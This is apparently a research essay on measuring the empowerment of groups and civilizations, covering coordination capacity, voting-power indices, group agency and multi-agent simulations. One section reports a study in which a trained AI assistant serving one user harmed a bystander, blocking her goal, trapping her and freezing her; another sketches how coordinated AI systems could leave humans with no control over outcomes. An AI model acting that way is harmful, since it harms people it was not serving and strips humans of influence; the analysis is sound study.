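People's separate empowerment scores can add up to 0 even when they have influence together. Suppose two switches control the lamp on a staircase, and the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up (an exclusive-or). The two people at the switches have 1 bit of empowerment between them. If one of them treats the other's switch as a coin toss, she has 0 bits, because the lamp is on half the time whichever way she sets hers. If she can see the other switch, she controls the lamp and has 1 bit. The same could be true of the other person, so while the pair has 1 bit throughout, their separate scores add up to 0 if each treats the other's switch as a coin toss and to 2 if each can see it.

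*Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights* (Peleg, 1998) gives a social version. Two people each choose between a white shirt and a blue one. If they dress at the same time, neither can make sure that the shirts match. If the second sees the first's shirt before dressing, he can make the shirts match or differ. Each has the right to choose his own shirt in both cases, but dressing second gives one of them control over whether the shirts match.

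### Eight billion yes-or-no choices

Suppose each of n = 8 billion people chooses yes or no, for example on whether to take a vaccine, and the state of the world is just the number who chose yes.

Under one plan, the group can produce any total from 0 to n. Making all n + 1 of them equally likely gives the coordinated capacity:

$$\log_2(n+1) = 32.9 \text{ bits}.$$

If members choose independently, each can still say yes with any probability. The choices alone determine the total, so the mutual information between the choices and the total equals the entropy of the total. Zhai (2000), in *On the Capacity Region of Multiple Access Adder Channel*, proved that independent choices maximize this entropy when everyone says yes with probability 1/2. The proof shows that if two members have different probabilities, moving both towards each other by the same amount always raises the entropy. Everybody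 must therefore share one probability at the maximum, and an earlier theorem shows that the best shared probability is 1/2.

The total is then the number of heads in n fair coin tosses. It has a mean of n/2 and a variance of n/4, and for large n it closely follows a normal distribution, whose entropy is ½ log₂(2πe × variance). The uncoordinated capacity is therefore

$$H_n \approx \tfrac12 \log_2\!\left(\frac{\pi e n}{2}\right) = 17.5 \text{ bits},$$

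where Hₙ stands for the entropy of the number of heads in n tosses.

For the separate empowerments, take one person and let everyone else toss a coin. By symmetry she also does best to say yes half the time. The entropy of the total is then Hₙ, and once an observer knows her choice, what remains uncertain is the total of the other n − 1 people. Her empowerment is the difference:

$$H_n - H_{n-1} \approx \tfrac12\log_2\frac{n}{n-1} \approx \frac{1}{2n\ln 2}.$$

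That is about 0.00000000009 bits. Multiplying by n gives 1/(2 ln 2) = 0.72 bits for all 8 billion people, however large n is.

So one group facing one choice has 32.9, 17.5 or 0.72 bits. The gap between 32.9 and 17.5 arises because independent choices cancel out. The standard deviation of n coin tosses is √n/2, or about 44,700 for 8 billion tosses, so the total nearly always lands within a few hundred thousand of 4 billion. The members effectively choose among about 185,000 totals out of 8 billion. They could shift the range of likely totals upwards by all leaning towards yes, but they would have to agree on how far to lean and change that agreement from one occasion to the next.

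This agreement takes surprisingly little. Suppose that a broadcaster announces a number p, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and each person then privately says yes with probability p. The chance of a total of k is

$$\int_0^1 \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}\,dp = \frac{1}{n+1},$$

the same for every k, so the group reaches its full coordinated capacity although nobody assigned a task to any individual. Of the 32.9 bits, the announcement supplies about 15.8 and people's private choices supply the other 17.1. Whoever picks the number therefore has at least 15.8 bits of empowerment, provided that people comply, while each listener has almost none.

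The second gap, between 17.5 and 0.72, comes from what people know. Suppose all 8 billion people stand in a line and each sees the choices of everyone in front. The last person sees all the other choices and has exactly 1 bit, since she decides between two adjacent totals. The person before her doesn't know the one choice still to come and has H₂ − H₁ = 0.5 bits. The one before that has 0.31. These contributions add up to exactly 17.5 bits, but the first 4 billion people contribute only half a bit between them, while the last 43,000 or so contribute half of the total. If everyone has to act as though at the front, the figure is 0.72. If everyone could act as though at the back, the separate empowerments would add up to 8 billion bits, far more than the group has under any assumption. The sum of members' empowerments is therefore not a reliable guide to the group's.

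All these figures depend on recording only the total. If the state included each person's answer, the capacity would be 8 billion bits with or without coordination, and each person would have 1 bit whatever the others did. So whether coordination matters depends partly on how the states are defined.

### Channels with many senders

Communication engineers have studied this situation for decades because many phones may have to send signals to a single mast. They call it a multiple-access channel, which has several senders, one receiver, and a table of probabilities for what the receiver gets given what everybody sent. The 8-billion-person case is the binary adder channel, for which Chang and Weldon derived bounds in *Coding for T-user multiple-access channels* (1979) that approach the true capacity as the number of senders grows. *Extended Shannon's Inequality and the Asymptotic Capacity of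 T-User Binary Added Channel* (1995) determined the large-group value exactly and found that Chang and Weldon's codes fell well short of it, so how to achieve it was still an open problem. Capacity is an upper limit, and a society that wanted to write 17.5 bits into a total would need a code that everyone had learned and many rounds in which to use it.

*Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2012) brought the multiple-access channel into the study of empowerment. It reduces the problem to two agents, one time step and a world that both can see in full. The agents can coordinate only through a common source of information, such as a shared memory or a signal. A group whose members each care about a different part of the future needs another model, the interference channel, in which each sender has its own receiver. *Multi-Agent Empowerment* uses that model.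 Two results from the 2012 paper apply directly to larger groups.

A common source can raise the total information the agents send into the world, but it cannot raise the part that doesn't come from the source. In the broadcaster example, once an observer knows the announced number, the population's choices carry 17.1 bits on average, and no announcement could raise that above the 17.5 bits people have without one. Coordination adds to what a group can do by letting its members carry out something already settled elsewhere. For a civilization, it might be settled by a parliament, a price system or a single ruler, and the formula for coordinated capacity does not distinguish among them.

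The other result is that coordination matters only where actions can collide. Capdepuy and colleagues put two agents on a line of tiles, where each can step left, step right or stay, but they can't share a tile. With two empty tiles between them, their joint empowerment is 3.17 bits whether or not they coordinate. With one tile between them, it is 2.92 bits without coordination and 3 with it, and when they are adjacent, 2.5 without and 2.58 with. If the agents cannot stay put, it is 2 bits in every position and coordination adds nothing, so the option to stay creates the coordination problem. This loosely fits the history of technology, since people had no need to coordinate their use of the radio spectrum before they could transmit.

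These gains are small, and Capdepuy and colleagues looked for larger ones. They computed both capacities for about 1.5 million channels with two senders, two options each and four outcomes. Coordination never more than doubled the capacity, and searches with other numbers of options found no exception. The 8-billion-person case is also within this limit, since coordination raises the capacity from 17.5 to 32.9 bits, a factor of 1.88. The factor approaches 2 as the group grows. If two people each say yes or no and only the total is visible, their capacity is 1.5 bits when they choose independently and log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits when they coordinate, which requires giving the same answer two thirds of the time. Capdepuy and colleagues could not explain why this gain of 0.085 bits is larger than the 0.082 bits of mutual information between the two people's choices.

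The doubling limit fails, however, when the menu is long. Suppose that two blocs of countries each name one of 1,024 technical standards. If they name the same one, the world adopts it. If not, a standard drawn at random from the 1,024 prevails. Under one plan the blocs can bring about any standard, which is 10 bits. If they choose independently, each can toss a coin between the same two standards, which gives 1.49 bits, and no independent method does much better. To see this, let pₖ and qₖ be the probabilities that the two blocs name standard k, and let s be the probability that they match. The information in the outcome is at most the information in whether they matched, plus, when they did, the information in which standard they matched on. This comes to

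$$I \le \sum_k q_k(-p_k\log_2 p_k) + \sum_k p_k(-q_k\log_2 q_k) - (1-s)\log_2(1-s).$$

The quantity −x log₂ x never exceeds 0.531. The first two terms are weighted averages of such quantities and the last is one of them, so the total is at most 1.6 bits, however many standards there are. Coordination raises the total at least sixfold here, and by more when there are more standards to choose from. Many of a civilization's choices are similar. Its members have to agree on one currency, border or treaty text out of a huge number of possible ones, and if they disagree, the result is left to chance.

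POWER and reachability do not measure any of this. If both blocs know which standard is best, each can name it without its choice depending on the other's at that moment. Similarly, 8 billion people can reach a total of exactly 3 billion if 3 billion particular people always say yes and the others always say no. Because POWER assumes the best policy for each goal, it is the same whether people follow one plan or choose independently, as long as everyone shares the goal and knows their part. In practice, settling the goal and assigning the parts is most of the work of politics, and POWER leaves it out even before we account for people who want different things.

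### What the rules let a group do

Groups that make decisions regularly have rules that turn their members' choices into an outcome, and economists have a precise way to describe what such a rule lets each part of a group achieve. An effectivity function lists, for every coalition, the sets of outcomes into which it can force the result whatever everyone else does. Moulin and Peleg introduced the idea in *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory* (1982), where it describes the blocking power of coalitions in a committee. In symbols, let g be the rule that turns everyone's strategies into an outcome. A coalition S is effective for a set of outcomes B if

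$$\exists\,\sigma_S\;\;\forall\,\sigma_{N\setminus S}:\quad g(\sigma_S,\sigma_{N\setminus S})\in B,$$

where σ_S is a choice of strategy for each member of S and N∖S is everyone outside it. This is the guaranteed sense of "reachable", applied to coalitions.

Peleg works through an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Angelina may marry Edwin, marry the judge or stay single, and everyone has the right to refuse. Angelina alone can guarantee that she stays single, while Edwin alone can guarantee only that she does not marry him. Nobody can bring about a marriage alone, but Angelina and Edwin together can guarantee theirs. Edwin and the judge can together guarantee that she stays single, and all three together can bring about any of the outcomes. However large the society, everybody acting together can produce any outcome, because Peleg builds that into the definition, which ignores obstacles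 to agreement. Societies differ in how small a coalition can be and still force, or prevent, the things that matter.

Peleg's version also shows how rules limit an action space. His constitution consists of a list of rights, an assignment of those rights to people and groups, and the sets of outcomes that each group may attain by using them. Duties such as paying taxes count as rights, and even coalitions can use only legal strategies. This is a sensible description of what a society can do in a given year, but over longer periods people rewrite the rules. Peleg observes that the constitution in one period determines which constitutions people can lawfully adopt in the next, so a modeller who looks a century ahead should count everything that a chain of lawful amendments could reach. His model excludes coups, which a modeller of civilizations would probably want to include.

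The sociologist James Coleman had asked a simpler question, how easily a group can act at all. In Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, an early version of a paper he published in 1971, he considered all the ways in which the members' votes could fall. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, sets out the definition. If w of the 2ⁿ possible combinations of votes lead to action, the power of the collectivity to act is

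$$A = \frac{w}{2^n}.$$

Coleman added two measures for individuals. A member's power to prevent action is the share of successful combinations that would fail if she withdrew her vote. Her power to initiate action is the share of unsuccessful combinations that would succeed if she added her vote. The table applies all three measures to a group of five.

| Rule | Combinations that lead to action | Power to act | Each member's power to prevent | Each member's power to initiate |
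| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One vote is enough | 31 of 32 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Three of five | 16 of 32 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Four of five | 6 of 32 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Unanimity | 1 of 32 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |
| One member decides alone | 16 of 32 | 0.50 | 1 for the dictator, 0 for others | 1 for the dictator, 0 for others |

The top row covers actions that one person can take alone, such as setting off a fire alarm or polluting a stream. Leech recounts Coleman's example of farmers along a stream, any one of whom can pollute it, whereas cleaning it up would probably take a majority. With five farmers, the group's power to pollute is 31/32 and its power to clean up is 16/32. Some of the most dangerous things a civilization can do may fall into the top row, since a single state or laboratory could do them.

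The last row shows why A is not enough to score a society. A dictatorship and a majority vote have the same power to act, so telling them apart requires the individual measures.

Raising the threshold reduces A more as a group grows. With 100 members, a rule that requires 67 votes gives A of about 0.0004. Adding members can also lower A when some members hold vetoes. Coleman found the United Nations Security Council nearly immobile as its founders designed it, and even less able to act after its enlargement. If we ignore abstentions, the original council needed the votes of all five permanent members and at least two of the other six, which happens in 57 of 2,048 combinations, or 2.8 per cent. The enlarged council needs all five and at least four of the other ten, which happens in 848 of 32,768, or 2.6 per cent.

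Britain and the United States faced this trade-off, without the formula, when they designed the International Monetary Fund in the 1940s. The Americans held 33 per cent of the votes, so the four-fifths majority they proposed for major decisions would give them a veto. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British side, objected that the rule would restrict changes America wanted as much as it would protect America from changes it did not want. Leech's calculations support him. Under the 85 per cent majority that the Fund came to require for special decisions, the United States can block any proposal but has almost no power to initiate action. The other members' power to initiate action and the Fund's own power to act are also close to zero.

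Coleman's measure treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is open to the objection that real members vote in blocs and talk beforehand. Five allies who always agree can act whenever they like under any rule in the table. Leech replies that the equal weights describe members' right to vote either way, not how they will vote. Coleman likewise said that the analysis could inform predictions of behaviour but not provide them. On that reading, A measures how much agreement a rule requires before a group can act.

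Empowerment doesn't measure how much agreement a voting rule requires. If the five members follow one plan, they can pass or reject a motion at any threshold, so their empowerment is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if they vote independently, because they can each choose a probability of voting yes that makes the motion pass half the time. Under unanimity, that probability is 0.87. Comparing institutions therefore requires something like Coleman's number as well as empowerment.

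### Is humanity one agent?

The coordinated capacity belongs to humanity, rather than to an imaginary planner, only if humanity can form and carry out a plan. Christian List and Philip Pettit have given the best-known argument that some groups can. On their account, companies, governments, churches and universities may be agents in their own right, because they have procedures for forming judgements and aims and acting on them. Acting together is not enough to make a group an agent. Their argument that such an agent is more than its members relies on votes on connected questions.

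Suppose that three officials must decide whether coal is dangerous, whether danger would justify a ban, and whether to ban it. Ann says yes to all three. Ben thinks coal is dangerous but that danger would not justify a ban, so he votes against one. Carla thinks danger would justify a ban but that coal is safe, so she also votes against one. Each official's views are consistent, but the majority views are not. Most of the officials think coal is dangerous and most think danger would justify a ban, yet most reject the ban. To act coherently, they need a procedure that overrides one of these majorities. They ban coal if they vote on the reasons and accept whatever follows, but not if they vote only on the conclusion. Two groups whose members hold identical opinions can therefore reach opposite decisions if they use different procedures.

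Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, rejects the conclusion that group agency cannot be reduced to the agency of individuals, arguing that it rests on an unstated premise about how members' attitudes determine a group's intentions. Scoring a civilization does not require settling this dispute, because both sides can accept the arithmetic of the three officials. It means that a modeller who knows what everybody thinks still cannot work out the group's policy without knowing the procedure for combining their views.

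*Five elements of group agency* (2023) lists what a group needs to be an agent. It must be able to act flexibly as its goals require, its members must follow its guidance, it needs an authorised spokesperson or a constructed voice that speaks for it, and as a result it must be able to make and honour commitments. States and large companies usually meet these conditions. Humanity as a whole has no spokesperson with the authority to commit everybody, though treaties can come close on single issues. Every UN member state has ratified the Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But its members are states, each of which can withdraw, and it covers only one family of chemicals.

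Political theorists ask a similar question about democracy. *Can there be a global demos?* (List and Koenig-Archibugi, 2009) takes an agency-based approach to whether the world's people could form a demos, a people capable of governing itself. It cites climate change, refugees and infectious disease as reasons the question matters, since no country can handle them alone. More recently, Koenig-Archibugi's *The Universal Republic* examines whether a democratic world state is feasible and desirable. If such a state existed, treating humanity as a single agent would be much more accurate.

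The coordinated capacity is worth computing even without a world state, because it sets an upper bound on what people can achieve. If an outcome is out of reach even under the best possible plan, no institutional reform will make it achievable, and researchers should look to technology. If people could achieve it with coordination but not without it, the obstacle is organisation. Kittel and colleagues' map gives an upper bound of this kind for climate policy.

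Treating the upper bound as a score to maximise is dangerous because coordinated capacity is the same whether a population reaches agreement by debate or obeys a ruler perfectly. If the score instead measures what people can now do together, replacing freedom and disagreement with obedience raises it. Someone guided by the capacity of humanity as one agent could easily end up recommending the autocracy that Forethought wants to prevent. In the broadcaster example, the population gained 15.4 bits over what it could do independently, but one person chose the number.

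### Who counts as a member

Using the figure of 8 billion means deciding who counts as a member. That figure includes infants, who take no part in collective choices, and excludes everything that is not a person. Excluding machines becomes harder to justify if AI systems buy, sell, write, negotiate and advise. Their actions change the state of the world, so a modeller who wants to know how far the civilization can steer its future may well count them as inputs.

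The total then rises. Return to the yes-or-no choice and add m AI systems, each of which also says yes or no. The uncoordinated capacity of everyone together is Hₙ₊ₘ. To find the people's part, suppose that they cannot see what the AI systems will do and that those systems say yes half the time, which is the behaviour that maximises the total. What people's choices contribute is the entropy of the full count minus the entropy of the AI systems' part:

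$$H_{n+m} - H_m \approx \tfrac12\log_2\frac{n+m}{m}.$$

If there is one AI system per person, this is half a bit. The last column of the table instead gives the people's part if they act on one plan while the AI systems still choose at random. It is roughly the logarithm of the ratio of 8 billion to the spread of the AI systems' total. All figures are in bits.

| AI systems taking part | Everyone, one plan | Everyone, independently | People's part, independently | People's part, one human plan |
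| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.9 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 32.9 |
| 8 billion | 33.9 | 18.0 | 0.50 | 15.4 |
| 72 billion | 36.2 | 19.2 | 0.08 | 13.8 |

Both measures of the civilization as a whole rise with each row, while the people's part falls, almost to zero if they do not coordinate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process. It argues that AI systems could gradually take over work and decisions in the economy, culture and government, and that people could lose their influence over all three without any sudden seizure of power. A civilization-wide score that counted AI systems as members could rise throughout this process.

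The two right-hand columns also differ greatly from each other. With 72 billion AI systems, people who act on one plan retain 13.8 bits and people who act separately retain less than 0.1 bits, so the ability to coordinate is worth far more to humans when they are a minority of the actors. Coordination would not be enough against AI systems that acted together and moved last. Once they had seen the human total, the 72 billion AI systems could bring the overall count to any figure between 8 and 72 billion, whatever people had done. In terms of effectivity functions, the AI systems could force any total in that range and people could force none of them.

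None of this follows if the AI systems simply carry out instructions. If an assistant says yes because its owner told it to, it is part of the owner's action, and the modeller should credit its influence to the owner. The human part then stays large, but it may belong to very few people. If one company's owners instruct all 72 billion systems, the systems act on one plan, and everyone else's choices are known, those owners have log₂(72 billion + 1), or about 36.1 bits.

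## Members' empowerment when each person's actions disturb the others'

In the yes-or-no vote, everybody tried to influence the same total. Much of what people want to control is more personal, such as where they live, what work they do and whether their street is quiet. Each person then has her own outcome, which other people's actions disturb. This suggests scoring a civilization by computing each member's empowerment over her own outcome and seeing how the scores change when members affect one another. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, did this for two agents in a grid world and found that their empowerment depended on how much they interacted and how much information they shared.

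### Other people as noise

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani, Nemenman and Tiomkin extend the calculation to groups of more than a hundred. They begin with the future that would follow if nobody did anything and ask how each agent could change it. Close to that undisturbed future they treat the world as linear, so that doubling a small push doubles its effect. The effects then fit into a table, which for three agents is

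$$F=\begin{pmatrix}F_{11}&F_{12}&F_{13}\\F_{21}&F_{22}&F_{23}\\F_{31}&F_{32}&F_{33}\end{pmatrix}.$$

Here Fₙₘ is the effect of agent m's actions, up to the horizon, on agent n's state at the horizon. The diagonal blocks hold each agent's effect on its own state, and the other blocks hold the effects between agents.

Agent n has its own sensor matrix, Cₙ, which might pick out its heading. Agent n does not know what the others will do, so their effects on its reading count as noise. Let Sₘ be a matrix that describes how widely agent m's possible actions vary, and let Nₙ be the noise of agent n's sensor. The total noise that agent n faces is

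$$\Sigma_n = N_n + \sum_{m\neq n} C_nF_{nm}S_mF_{nm}^\top C_n^\top,$$

and its empowerment in bits is

$$E_n = \max_{S_n}\ \tfrac12\log_2\frac{\det\!\left(C_nF_{nn}S_nF_{nn}^\top C_n^\top+\Sigma_n\right)}{\det\Sigma_n},\qquad \operatorname{tr}S_n\le P_n.$$

The condition on the right limits how much the agent's actions can vary in total, much as the strength of a motor would.

If each agent has one action and one sensor reading, the formula reduces to ½ log₂(1 + signal/noise). Suppose a woman's actions can produce a variance of 15 in her outcome, and her sensor noise has a variance of 1. On her own she has ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits of empowerment. If a neighbour's actions move her outcome half as far as her own do, the noise variance rises to 4.75 and she has 1.03 bits. If they move it just as far, the noise variance is 16 and she has 0.48 bits.

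An agent that can act in several ways has to divide its effort among them. Engineers call the best division water-filling, because it resembles pouring water into a vessel with an uneven floor. The floor is higher where there is more noise relative to the agent's effect, so the agent puts less effort there. When one agent puts effort into something, it raises the floor there for the others. Shah and colleagues therefore let the agents take turns recalculating their divisions, with the others' held fixed, until no division changes. The group is then at a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can raise its own empowerment by changing only its own choice.

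The equilibrium may be bad for everybody. Suppose two radio operators share two frequencies. Each has 30 units of power, the noise is 1 unit, and each operator's receiver picks up half the power of the other's signal. At equilibrium, both spread their power evenly and have 1.47 bits of empowerment each. If they agreed to take one frequency each, both would have 2.48 bits. But an operator who quietly moved a quarter of her power onto the other's frequency would then have 2.55 bits, so the agreement needs trust or enforcement. Individual scores computed at equilibrium describe what people have when each looks after herself, which can be well below what they could all have.

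### How far other people's effects reach

Each agent has to add up the disturbance from all the others, so the computation in each round grows with the square of the group's size. A flock of 125 agents has 15,500 cross-effects, and a population of 8 billion has about 6 × 10¹⁹. Shah and colleagues found that cross-effects in their flock fell sharply with distance. The average was 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ in the closest band of distances, about 700 times smaller in the next band, and 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ in the farthest. About a tenth of the pairs were in the closest band, and the calculation could ignore nearly all the others. It then needs only each agent's neighbourhood, so the computation per agent stops growing with the group.

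The shortcut works for a civilization only where people's effects fade with distance. Sound from a party next door fades, but carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, and one laboratory accident could start a pandemic. Even very weak effects can add up. Suppose each of 8 billion people moves everybody else's outcome one ten-thousandth as far as her own. Each stranger adds only 0.00000015 to the noise in a person's outcome, but together they add 1,200, which cuts her empowerment from 2 bits to 0.009. With only 100 such neighbours, she would still have 2.00 bits. So a modeller would have to check the sum of the small effects before dropping any of them.

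### Two pendulums and two flocks

Shah and colleagues also let simulated agents act on their scores. An egoistic agent chooses the action that will give it the most empowerment at the next moment, assuming the others do nothing. An altruistic agent does the same for a partner the experimenters specify.

In the smaller experiment, two pendulums swing on separate hinges, with an elastic tendon joining their tips. Each agent can turn only its own hinge, observes only its own angle and looks 1.3 seconds ahead. It has most control when its pendulum is upright, because a slight push then decides which way the pendulum falls. Shah and colleagues varied both agents' strength. When one egoistic agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there, and the tendon held the weaker one down. When their strengths were similar, both could rise, though each generally had less empowerment than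 a dominant agent. No egoistic agent reached the top with a torque below about 0.5.

When the right-hand agent was then made altruistic, the left-hand one rose at many more settings, including some where it was too weak to right itself, and the range widened as the helper grew stronger. The agents' bodies had not changed, so the weaker agent's options depended on what the stronger one was trying to do. In the dominant case, one agent's large gain could outweigh the other's loss in a simple sum but not under a rule that favours the worst-off, so anyone combining the agents' scores has to choose how to weigh them.

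The larger experiment uses a model of flocking that the physicist Tamás Vicsek and colleagues published in 1995. Agents move at the same speed, and each turns towards the average heading of its neighbours. Shah and colleagues gave each of 125 agents some control over its own turning and a sensor for its own heading. With that control switched off, the flock soon moved in one direction, and the agents' average empowerment fell steadily, because any agent that turns away realigns with its neighbours.

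When every agent instead maximised its own empowerment, average empowerment stayed much higher. The agents formed bands that travelled in two opposite directions, rather than settling on a common heading or becoming disordered. Each agent therefore had neighbours moving in the same direction as itself.

In a last variant, 99 of the 100 agents maximised the empowerment of the remaining one, the "leader". The leader's empowerment rose, but no other agent benefited. The 99 lined up with one another, and the leader moved against them. Shah and colleagues describe this as a collective giving up its freedom of direction so that one member can differ from the group.

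### When keeping options open holds a group together

Charlesworth and Turner (2019) found the opposite in *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*. They simulated agents that move so as to keep as many different futures as possible within reach, a rule they call future state maximisation. Each of the 50 disc-shaped agents has a ring of 40 light sensors, and each sensor registers whether other agents block more than half of its field. At every step, an agent can continue at normal speed, speed up, slow down, or turn 15 degrees left or right. It considers every sequence of four moves, assuming that all the other agents go straight on, and makes the move that leads to the largest number of different views. A path that ends in a collision adds no further views.

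In effect, each agent counts the states it can reach, where a state is the pattern on its sensors. The rule does not reward staying together or moving in the same direction, yet the agents formed a tight swarm with an alignment of about 0.98, where 1 means that all headings are identical. This is within 1 per cent of the usual value for starling flocks. Collisions were 100 to 1,000 times rarer than in a control.

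Charlesworth and Turner explain that agents seeking variety become orderly because the rule values variety in their future views, not in the swarm's current state. An agent close to others that are moving the same way can change its view a great deal by shifting slightly, so an orderly swarm offers the most variety in the future. The result depends on the number of sensors each agent has. With too many, every view is unique, so counting views no longer distinguishes one move from another, and with too few, the views lose their detail. The swarm also broke into smaller groups if the agents started too far apart or facing in very different directions, because none of them could then foresee the orderly swarm within the four steps it looked ahead. Under a similar rule in *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion* (2023), agents that maximise an entropy of future views settle into several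 distinct modes of motion.

Shah and colleagues stress that the choice of sensor matters in this contrast. An agent that observes only other agents has nothing left to control if it leaves the group, because it then sees only empty sky. For an agent that observes its own heading, neighbours are mainly a hindrance. The sensor may not explain the whole difference, though, because Vicsek's model has a built-in pull towards alignment and Charlesworth and Turner's does not.

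A simpler model supports the same interpretation. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (Chen and Prokopenko, 2024) computes empowerment in the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism, on a grid of 2,500 sites. Each site points up or down and can flip, and its sensor measures how well its direction matches those of its four neighbours. If two neighbours point up and two point down, flipping doesn't change the sensor reading, so the site has 0 bits of empowerment. Otherwise, flipping reverses the reading and the site has 1 bit. When the sites don't influence one another, the neighbours are evenly split in 6 of 16 equally likely arrangements, so average empowerment is 0.625 bits. When the sites influence one another strongly, nearly all of them align and the average approaches 1 bit.

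Alignment therefore lowers average empowerment in Vicsek's flock and raises it in the magnet. By analogy, members of a uniform society may have little control over how they live but a great deal over whether they fit in. Their empowerment would be low if the modeller observed their way of life and high if the modeller observed their standing with the neighbours.

The agents in these models have no destination. In *Causal Entropy, Control and Leadership Dynamics* (Turley and Turner, 2026), all 50 agents maximised the variety of their future views, but two, six or ten of them also had a preferred direction, with half of these preferring one direction and half its mirror image. When the preference was weak or the directions differed little, the group stayed together. With stronger preferences, the agents that held them left and took some of the others along. With very strong preferences, they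 left whether or not anybody followed.

Turley and Turner then made every agent align with its four nearest neighbours. Moderate alignment kept the group together best. Too much let it split into several flocks, each moving in perfect step, because the drive for varied views that had held the agents together now counted for little. Real societies have both forces, since people gain options from living near others but also want different things. A measure that records only the options would not show why a society might break apart.

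### An assistant for one person in a room of three

An agent may also disturb another person while helping someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues study an AI assistant that serves one user while a bystander shares the space in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025). Their test worlds, called Disempower-Grid, are five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal, which reappears elsewhere when they reach it. The assistant learns by trial and error to serve the user, and its training ignores the bystander.

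They define bystander disempowerment as a comparison. Let J_B be the bystander's empowerment added up over an episode, with later steps discounted. Then

$$D_B = J_B(\text{reference assistant}) - J_B(\text{trained assistant}),$$

and the trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D_B is positive. The reference assistant acts at random. To estimate empowerment, they give each of the bystander's possible first moves equal probability, let everybody move at random until the third step and measure how much her position then reveals about her first move. The estimate thus depends mainly on the obstacles that the assistant has already created, and less on what it would do to her next.

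The experiment used 100 generated layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. Assistants were trained either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
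| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that disempowerment is a general phenomenon, but most of their table doesn't support so strong a claim. Their definition counts any loss, however small, so an assistant that harmed the bystander as often as it helped her would score about 50 per cent, and most of the rates are near that. The clear exception is the goal-inferring assistant's 96 per cent. Yang and colleagues suspect that this assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that obscures the user's goal, and freezes her to remove it. The empowerment-maximising assistant already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so it gains less by freezing her. Its 27 per cent may understate the harm, since a random assistant with the power to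 freeze presumably uses it on the bystander too, which lowers the baseline.

The assistant harmed the bystander in several ways, though nobody had asked it to hinder her. An assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on that goal for the rest of the episode. One that could also pull boxes sometimes built a narrow passage and stopped inside it. In a third layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant harmed her by leaving the box there, because the user had no reason to go to that corner.

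The only remedy Yang and colleagues tried was to train the assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, with equal weights. They tested it on 110 layouts in which an agent had to fetch a key before entering its goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In 52 per cent of these 106 layouts, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it made no significant difference. The bystander reached her goals more often, but the user reached hers significantly less often. Yang and colleagues note that the method does not determine how much weight each person should get, and that with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what each of them can do, which may be unrealistic.

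### A hundred boats

The joint objective adds up two people's empowerment. Adding up everyone's would give a single number for a civilization, but this number can collapse just when the group becomes able to move together.

Suppose a hundred boats are at sea, and each skipper can vary her heading with a variance of 15, against noise with a variance of 1. Each skipper has 2 bits of empowerment over her own heading, for a total of 200 bits. If the skippers steer independently, their choices mostly cancel out in the fleet's average heading, which has a variance of only 15/100 = 0.15. The noise in the average has a variance of 1/100, so together the skippers have ½ log₂(1 + 0.15/0.01) = 2 bits of empowerment over the average heading.

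If the boats instead form a convoy in which every boat must copy the first, the average heading varies as widely as a single boat's, and the fleet's course carries ½ log₂(1 + 15/0.01) = 5.28 bits. The lead skipper still has 2 bits of empowerment over her own heading, and the other 99 have none. The sum of the skippers' empowerment falls from 200 bits to 2, while the fleet's control over its course more than doubles.

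Maximising the sum of members' empowerment would break up the convoy, much as the egoistic agents kept Vicsek's flock from agreeing on a direction. Maximising control over the common course would forbid boats to leave. Maximising coordinated capacity can lead to the same mistake if the measure doesn't distinguish agreement from obedience. A modeller needs both the sum and the measure of common control, because each misses a loss that the other measures.

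One objection is that the example depends on locking the boats together. Empowerment measures what a person could do, so a skipper who follows by choice keeps her 2 bits. If all the skippers follow by choice, the sum stays at 200 and the fleet still has 5.28 bits over its course. On this view, the fall in the sum is useful information because it shows that people have lost the ability to leave. This seems right, but some joint projects work only if people cannot easily leave. If any skipper may leave, the skippers cannot promise to arrive together. The sum would count every binding promise as a loss, even when the project depends on it.

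The horizon also matters. A law that makes everyone drive on the same side of the road takes a choice away from every driver, and empowerment measured over one second would reflect only that loss. Over an hour, each driver's empowerment is higher because the law lets them reach far more places. So the conflict between the sum of individual empowerment and the group's capacity may shrink at longer horizons, at least for cooperation that eventually gives its members more options.

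One could also change what the members observe. Suppose each skipper observes only the fleet's average heading. When they steer independently, each has about 0.007 bits of empowerment over that heading, and the sum is 0.68 bits. In the locked convoy the sum is 5.28 bits. The sum now rises with the group's ability to move together, so the conflict disappears, but the lead skipper holds all of the convoy's empowerment.

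## POWER when many agents hold different goals

We can compute the skippers' empowerment without knowing where any of them wants to go. But computing POWER requires a distribution over goals, because it averages the best value an agent could attain for each goal, and the members of a group may have incompatible goals. The single-agent formula could be extended to score each member, given what the others do, or to give the group one score.

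### Holding everyone else's strategy fixed

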